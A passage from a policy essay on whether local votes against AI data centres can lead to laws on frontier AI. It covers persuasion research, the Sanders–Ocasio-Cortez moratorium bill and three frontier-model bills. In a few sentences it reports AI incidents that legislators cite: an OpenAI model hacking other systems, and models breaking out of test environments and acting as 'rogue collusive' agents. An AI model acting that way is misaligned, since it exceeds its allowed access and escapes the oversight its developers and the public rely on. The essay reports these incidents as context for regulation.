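| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
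| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of the difference. In a general election, most voters can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have already heard anything else they want to know. A ballot measure has no party label, so voters can learn something from a leaflet or a conversation that they will use.

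The proposal therefore has its best chance of changing votes when the data centre itself is on the ballot. Persuasion is likely to change far fewer votes when citizens must vote against a councillor or governor, except perhaps in local races without party labels. The result for ballot measures also calls for some caution, because 12 of its 23 estimates come from a single study of mailings, and Kalla and Broockman expect that early persuasion may fade on ballot measures too. A three-point shift would have changed none of November's lopsided results.

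A campaign can deal with some of this by contacting people again just before the vote. Keeping them recruiting is harder. Someone who loses interest after a few weeks has only those weeks to recruit others, which lowers the reproduction number. Explaining the argument to others might keep it fresh in the recruiter's mind, but that would help only those who had already started recruiting.

### A headline about dry taps

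People can also keep the action while changing the reason. Carlson's dissertation, *Through the Grapevine* (2019), found that people who pass on news add calls to action that were not in the original. WashU's page about Carlson's later book of the same name sums up the result: information becomes "sparse, more biased, less accurate, and more mobilizing" as it spreads. "Vote against the data centre" is short and tells people what to do, so it should survive being passed on. The reason attached to it may be whichever one people hear most often, which for data centres is usually water.

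Masley uses one headline to show how beliefs about water form. He thinks it may be the most influential ever written about data centres, and it left readers with the idea that one had made its neighbours' taps run dry. By his account, the story was about the data centre's construction, not the water it used once it was running. The subheading referred to a separate part of the article about Arizona, where drought had forced the state to slow home building and companies were also building data centres. Masley says the article gave no figures to connect the two. He thinks an intelligent person in a hurry would almost inevitably conclude that the computers had used up the water.

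If he is right, two stories merged into a third that neither supported, before any reader had repeated it. The alarming part, the dry taps, stayed the same, but their cause changed from building work to cooling. Much the same happened to the facts about triclosan.

Masley is well known for rebutting claims like this one, so he is not a neutral judge, and he infers what readers believed from the wording instead of asking them. People who tell pollsters that they worry about water may be thinking of a real shortage nearby. If building work did damage somebody's supply, that person has a valid complaint. The error about the cause still matters, because a company could switch to a cooling system that uses hardly any water without preventing the same damage at its next site.

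He also mentions the mistaken belief that every question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water, and says that people pick up such rumours on social media. Repetition can make a claim more convincing even to people who have reason to doubt it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports two experiments in which people, including those who accepted climate science, found climate-sceptical claims truer when they had seen them before.

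People pass on the extinction argument in towns where residents already talk about water. A supporter might tell a friend that the data centre is dangerous because of the AI it will train. The friend tells a neighbour only that it is dangerous, and the neighbour assumes the danger is to the river. All three vote no, so nobody can tell from the result where the reason changed. A campaign could find out by asking new recruits to explain in their own words why they joined, before telling them anything.

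### Leaflets and slogans

Supporters don't have to retell the argument from memory. If they all hand out the same leaflet or send the same link, the tenth person reads exactly what the second person read. This is probably the best remedy available for most of these problems. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, the sixth person in one branch of each chain received the original articles as well as the fifth person's message. These participants distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the branch without the articles. However, the articles did not clearly make their messages less negative.

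A sender's comment can also change what readers take from a text. In *What to Believe*, Anspach and Carlson (2020) found that comments on social media regularly misrepresent the news articles they link to. People who were shown an article preview with a misleading comment attached tended to report the false information from the comment, even though the preview contained the correct information. If someone forwards the five premises with the comment "they're stealing our water!", many readers will remember the claim about water rather than the premises.

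Some recipients will ask an AI model for a summary instead of reading the leaflet. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short invented news story through chains of 100 AI models, each of which passed on what it selected as important. On average, about nine of the story's 26 details survived. Few people will read a summary that has been through 100 models, but most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared. In related tests, the models also toned down emotional language. AI models therefore seem to lose both the facts and the alarm, whereas people seem to lose the facts but keep the alarm.

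People can repeat a slogan almost any number of times without changing it, because it is short. "AI could kill us all. Vote no" contains the argument's first premise and its conclusion, and repetition may make it more believable. It leaves out why this data centre matters, whether the company will build elsewhere, and how anyone would use the extra time. Critics of the compute route attack these missing premises, so a person who knows only the slogan will struggle in their first serious argument.

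A better slogan could include one more premise. "Not here, not anywhere" at least makes it clear that moving the data centre to the next county would not satisfy the campaign. But it doesn't mention AI, and somebody worried about water or noise could use the same slogan.

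## Whether data-centre votes lead to laws on AI itself

Politicians can see how a town voted on a data centre but not why, so a voter who has forgotten most of the extinction argument, or never heard it, puts as much pressure on them as one who knows it well. The political route works only if that pressure leads to laws on AI itself, and politicians have much easier ways to answer angry voters.

David Karpf, a political scientist who writes about the technology industry, calls data-centre activism a "bankshot", a pool shot that bounces off the cushion before reaching its target. He expects local fights to slow construction. AI companies rely on investors who believe a radically different future is about to arrive, and Karpf thinks they will stop believing this once building slows. When the funding runs out and the bubble bursts, he expects company heads to have less power and the public to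 have more say over AI.

Karpf was replying to a newspaper column that called data centres a distraction. He concedes that their energy use would not be among his ten biggest worries about AI. But he recommends fighting over zoning because state and local politicians might listen, whereas Congress rarely passes laws and its members fear the industry's campaign money. He compares this with faked pornography, where a victim who complains about copyright is much more likely to get the images taken down than one who complains about harassment.

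Some of what Karpf predicted has come true, though perhaps not for the reasons he gave. AI shares fell sharply in November, but as MacCarthy and Klaus argued, investors were already worried about revenue before the vote. Karpf was also too pessimistic about Congress, whose members had written three serious bills on frontier models by early December. And his argument doesn't show that voting against data centres would reduce the risk of extinction, because a public with more power over AI could use it to protect jobs and do nothing about superintelligence.

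Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, and Saul Levin, a community organiser, see blocked projects as leverage. They argue in *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (Taylor and Levin, 2026) that technology executives have a direct line to President Trump and the money to influence other politicians, so people with neither need another way to make companies listen. They quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also treats a moratorium as leverage rather than the end goal.

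Local votes against data centres give people leverage over AI companies mainly if they lead Congress to halt construction, or make companies fear that it will. Leverage depends on being able to offer a deal. A striking union can promise to return to work when the employer raises wages, but a county board that refuses a data centre can't promise to approve it once Congress regulates AI. The board doesn't control Congress, and the developer may have found another site long before then. Congress could offer such a deal because it can both halt construction nationwide and write the rules.

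Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, hinted at that fear in March. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was gambling on limited regulation: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." A company that expects Congress to choose between a safety law and a ban on construction has good reason to support the safety law.

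AI safety campaigners may also need allies because there are so few of them. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with other constituencies. He expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the groups that organise will shape the law.

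### From county boards to Congress

Local opposition to data centres grew into a proposal for a national halt. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Noor) describes towns and counties passing temporary bans from August 2025. That December, more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental group Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders became the first lawmaker to back them. When Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February 2026, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had considered the idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier.

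In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. Their statement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), cites more than 100 local moratoriums. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Ocasio-Cortez said Congress had a "moral obligation" to stand with the communities that passed them.

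The groups that wrote to Congress were worried about electricity bills and the climate, but Sanders was also listening to people who fear extinction. In February he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. Together they have probably done more than anyone to spread that fear. Sanders had already supported a moratorium for about two months, so they didn't give him the idea, but they may have influenced the bill's contents, as Yudkowsky's story about the export provision suggests.

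### What the bill would halt

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, including projects already under way. Its definition covers any site, whatever its size, that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers.

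This pause is much stricter than most state and local rules. It covers a 26-megawatt building, roughly enough to train a typical 2026 Claude model, which is too small for New York's pause. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and also ensured the following:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things.
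- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent it from displacing them and share the wealth it creates.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. To meet that standard, a country might need rules on jobs and electricity bills as well as on dangerous AI, so probably no country would qualify at first.

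For someone worried about extinction, the conditions have a serious gap. Federal officials would review products before release, but a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. A good safety law also would not lift the halt unless Congress dealt with jobs, wealth, subsidies and the climate, so companies would gain little by conceding on safety alone. A later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

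The bill refers to the risk of human extinction, though it never uses the word "extinction". Its findings quote Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe us out. They also quote a call by Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The findings give more space to jobs. Six of the ten warnings that open them mention work, and only Hinton's is plainly about extinction.

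Sanders was more explicit at the launch. Noor reports that he said leading scientists had told him that AI beyond human control would pose "a profound threat to the very survival of the human race". Asterisk considers his concern genuine, pointing out that in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, he wrote to President Reagan to warn that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet.

Ocasio-Cortez speaks of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", which could mean several things. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her office in June, lists nearly the same conditions as the March announcement but replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". The change may mean little, but it is also what one would expect if the coalition were gradually dropping extinction from its message.

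Nine other Democrats cosponsored the House version when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, giving it ten supporters in a chamber of 435. Noor thought the Senate bill highly unlikely to pass. Both versions will lapse when a new Congress begins in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Pausing buildings without pausing AI

Politicians took up pausing data-centre construction much faster than pausing AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania supported a pause on data centres. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, also supported one, with conditions. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised a moratorium until legislation passed.

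Axios also asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, but hardly any criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticism: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

His question is worth asking every politician who supports a pause, because the conditions for ending it show its purpose. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia would lift a statewide halt for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, pollute, make noise or depend on secrecy agreements and special deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A data centre could meet all of these conditions and still be used to develop superintelligence.

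Washington has responded to the backlash mainly by trying to limit electricity bills, which would not make any AI model safer. In July the White House got governors and power companies to join a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from higher bills, as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*. The House passed a bill with a similar aim, but a Democratic senator blocked it because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

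Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident in July. After his party's heavy losses in November, he called for a moratorium on data centres before it gives up its Senate majority. Newsweek treats the call as a reaction to those losses. Voting against data centres is supposed to put this kind of pressure on politicians, but Hawley responded with a proposal to restrict data centres rather than AI itself.

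### A protest and a pledge

In the summer, two campaigns linked data centres to the AI they run. Humans First, which describes its policy as "America First", planned rallies against data centres for 18 July in at least 13 places in five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and helped organise the rally that came before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

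Kremer objected both to the data centres and to "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". She had recently led a letter from conservative leaders calling for strict vetting of AI. But the rallies' website listed the dangers as secrecy, water, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Someone who came because of that list would not have come out of concern about dangerous AI, though they might have heard about it from the stage.

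The other campaign, the AI Pact, combines promises about data centres with promises about AI itself. In August, Wired's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* (2026) reported that more than 15 candidates had signed its five promises. One is to seek mandatory safety reviews for AI models. Others are to support a dividend for workers, let people sue over harm that models cause, and ban tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centres. The founders drew up the promises after talking to AI safety groups and other political organisations, and a progressive political action committee paid for the campaign.

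The pact does not ask for a moratorium, because its founders wanted candidates with strong trade union ties to be able to sign, and several unions want the construction work. Every signatory was a Democrat except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Osborn told Wired that he seemed to have little in common with a "hardcore MAGA" voter until he asked about AI and data centres, on which they agreed completely.

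That conversation is a small example of the political route, and the pact gives a politician a way to act on it. A signatory who wins votes by attacking data centres has also promised to support safety reviews. But such promises are easy to break, and most of the signatories would probably have supported safety reviews anyway.

### What prompted the bills on frontier models

By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most capable AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the moratorium bill.

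| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | What the sponsors point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt construction until Congress passes laws on AI, jobs and data centres | Warnings about jobs and human survival, electricity bills, local moratoriums |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Have independent organisations check models, without binding federal safety standards | Support for AI rules among midterm voters |
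| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Expert warnings, rogue AI agents |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding standards | AI incidents, expert warnings |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which closes the gap in the moratorium bill. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. People who fear extinction want this kind of law, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

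The sponsors of the AI safety legislation do not credit the data-centre movement, or mention data centres at all, in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs talks about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer cites recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Schiff gave similar reasons in September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) refers to "rogue collusive AI agents" and to years of hearing about an existential threat to humankind.

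Trahan gives voters more of the credit, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that they backed guardrails on AI in the midterms. This supports the idea that elections affect what politicians propose for AI, but voters could have wanted guardrails for many reasons besides data centres.

The timing also suggests that incidents mattered more. In July, soon after an OpenAI model hacked other systems, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts (ARI, 2026). Both the bill and the letter came before the November ballot measures, though well after local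 opposition had become national news.

Still, politicians may not know or admit everything that moves them. Beyer could sincerely be thinking about rogue agents and also feel safer about a strict bill because voters are so angry with AI companies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after such a summer Congress had an 80% chance of producing bills like these without the fight over data centres, and a 90% chance with it. Given that the bills exist, the chance that they exist because of the fight is then one in nine, or about 11%. The movement could have had a real effect of this kind without anyone noticing it in any particular bill.

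Researchers could look for this effect by comparing members of Congress whose districts held data-centre votes in November with similar members whose districts did not. If the first group is more likely to cosponsor frontier-AI bills in the new Congress, there will be much better evidence for the political route than there is now.

Some organisations already connect the two causes. Demand Progress Action signed the September letter, and Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* lists Demand Progress among the groups campaigning for the moratorium bill. Such a group can recruit someone angry about a data centre and later ask them to write to a senator about frontier models.

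The federal government has also shown that it can regulate AI models without opposing data centres. The Trump administration promotes data centres, yet Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving models. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

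### The risk of an easy win

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) that companies may prefer a fight over data centres to one over AI itself. They think companies can overcome protests at the sites that matter most to them and live with losing many of the others. A politician can then look tough by announcing a moratorium on data centres without restricting AI models.

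Schneier and Sanders believe that talk of superintelligence mostly adds to the AI companies' mystique, and they would rather tax AI computation, limit corporate power and build AI under public control. But their warning applies equally to someone who fears extinction.

Taylor and Levin reply that local fights make broader reforms more likely, including basic controls on AI. They point to Maine, where Governor Janet Mills suspended her Senate campaign days after vetoing the state's data-centre ban, leaving the race to a rival who supported it. Her campaign was probably in trouble before the veto. Other politicians may still have learned not to veto data-centre bans, but that is a narrower lesson than supporting controls on AI.

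Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking candidates for commitments on both data centres and AI itself, as the AI Pact does. A candidate who promises to oppose a data centre has not promised anything about AI. If campaigners also ask about testing frontier models, the candidate has to answer or visibly avoid the question.

Partisanship is another danger. The LessWrong critic of the Sanders bill feared that opponents would use its left-wing associations against better laws. This is less worrying for limits on data centres themselves, since the restrictive side won easily in Republican towns in November. But the proposals that tie data centres to AI safety come mostly from the left. Every cosponsor of the House moratorium was a Democrat, as were all but one of the pact's signatories.

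The frontier-AI bills are not much more bipartisan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the new version, which leaves Maloy as the only Republican sponsor among the three. Hawley and Humans First are therefore valuable to anyone who wants laws that survive a change of government. A campaigner in a conservative county might also do better to mention them rather than Sanders.

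### Whether allies stay

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He told Transformer that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns may stop campaigning on extinction risk, because the demands that attract supporters don't necessarily make good policy. He also fears that a badly run movement could damage the field's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

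Allies who joined for local reasons also have little reason to stay once the data centre has been stopped or built. The Monterey Park campaign won its ban on local grounds, so its supporters could now feel that their work is done, whatever happens in AI laboratories.

McCoy answers that extinction will be left out of legislation anyway if people who worry about it stay away from ordinary politics. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction, also believes in taking "side roads" through worries about children and data centres. The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. The moratorium bill came out of a broad coalition, and its safety condition is weak and only one item in a long list. The SAFE AI Act has much stronger safety rules, but its sponsors wrote it in response to incidents and experts, with no obvious mass movement behind them.

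A former PauseAI organiser wrote on LessWrong that they had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to eventually worry about extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, it "literally got zero uptake". Campaigns about copyright also drew little media attention.

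The organiser concluded that extinction should be central to everything the group does, with current events used as occasions to raise it. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, its signs, speeches and a comic sketch presented extinction as a main reason to care.

This is one person's recollection of a few attempts, none of which involved data centres. A shared post is also a weak test. If 5% of the 80,000 members saw it and it would lead one in 4,000 of them to join a campaign, PauseAI should have expected one recruit, with a 37% chance of getting none. If it would lead one in 400 to join, PauseAI should have expected ten, and getting none would have been extremely unlikely. So the account is good evidence that seeing a post doesn't lead large numbers of artists to join PauseAI, but weak evidence about what happens when neighbours work together for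 months to stop a data centre.

The account is also consistent with the trials in which environmental arguments made people more willing to act than the extinction argument did. Those trials measured willingness to act on AI's harms, while the organiser was trying to get people who cared about something else to adopt a new worry. If both are right, a coalition may win votes against data centres without producing many people who will fight for a law on superintelligence.

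### May a campaigner argue from water?

Someone who follows the proposal exactly gives extinction as their reason, so they aren't hiding it. But a campaigner who has read the message trials will be tempted to talk about water instead. Whether this is honest depends on what the campaigner says and what the listener is relying on.

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction can honestly give a local reason for opposing a data centre, as long as the reason is true. If the data centre will raise electricity bills, neighbours have good reason to want to know. People often have several reasons for a vote and offer the one that matters most to the listener. But if a neighbour asks whether the campaigner would accept a data centre that paid for its own power, the honest answer is no.

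Staying silent about a motive is harder to judge, since nobody owes a stranger a full account of their beliefs. Sanders, for example, reasonably put his most popular reasons first. Anyone can read the bill, and he talked about human survival at its launch, so he wasn't hiding the others. In a reply to readers, an Asterisk writer still found it "pretty revealing" that his public message led with electricity, the environment and jobs while the bill opens with warnings about AI.

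Hiding a motive becomes deceptive when other people's plans depend on it. Suppose a residents' group is negotiating with a data-centre developer, and its chair secretly fears that AI will cause human extinction. The developer offers a cooling system that uses hardly any water, and money for the fire service. Most members would accept, but the chair would reject any offer and keeps finding new faults in this one. The members thought they had chosen someone who wanted what they wanted. The chair should have told them before taking the job, and it would have been enough to say, "I'd oppose this even if they fixed the water."

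Campaigners also benefit from being open, because secrecy is one of residents' main complaints about developers. Taylor and Levin relay an attendee's account of an industry conference where a speaker described going undercover in bars and churches to find out how likely a community was to resist a data centre. A resident who learned that a fellow campaigner had been hiding their real purpose might resent the campaigner much as they resent the developer.

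A campaigner who knows that a data centre will use little water but tells people it will drain their wells is lying, and the popularity of the claim doesn't make that acceptable. Repeating a frightening figure without checking it is not much better.

Lying about water use may damage the campaign's credibility, while one vote gained by the lie has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction. This weakens the case a committed believer might make, that a chance of saving eight billion people justifies the lie. Losing credibility is unusually harmful here because campaigners are asking people to trust a warning about something they have never seen. A neighbour who catches a campaigner lying about water use, which they can check on a meter, has little reason to believe the same person about superintelligence.

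### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

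These details suggest that he was afraid of AI, but they come from early reports, not court findings. None of them connects the attack with data centres. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, and the two reportedly had no connection with him.

PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Organisations have also had to deal with violent language from their own side. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race between them. He later said he regretted the wording.

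A campaign that tells strangers a company may kill their children has to consider that someone might respond with violence. Transformer's comparison with climate change is fairly reassuring, since decades of warnings about catastrophe have led to less violence against oil executives than one might expect. Climate campaigners have also given frightened people many lawful ways to act, and supporters of the three commitments can do the same by telling people when the next zoning hearing is.
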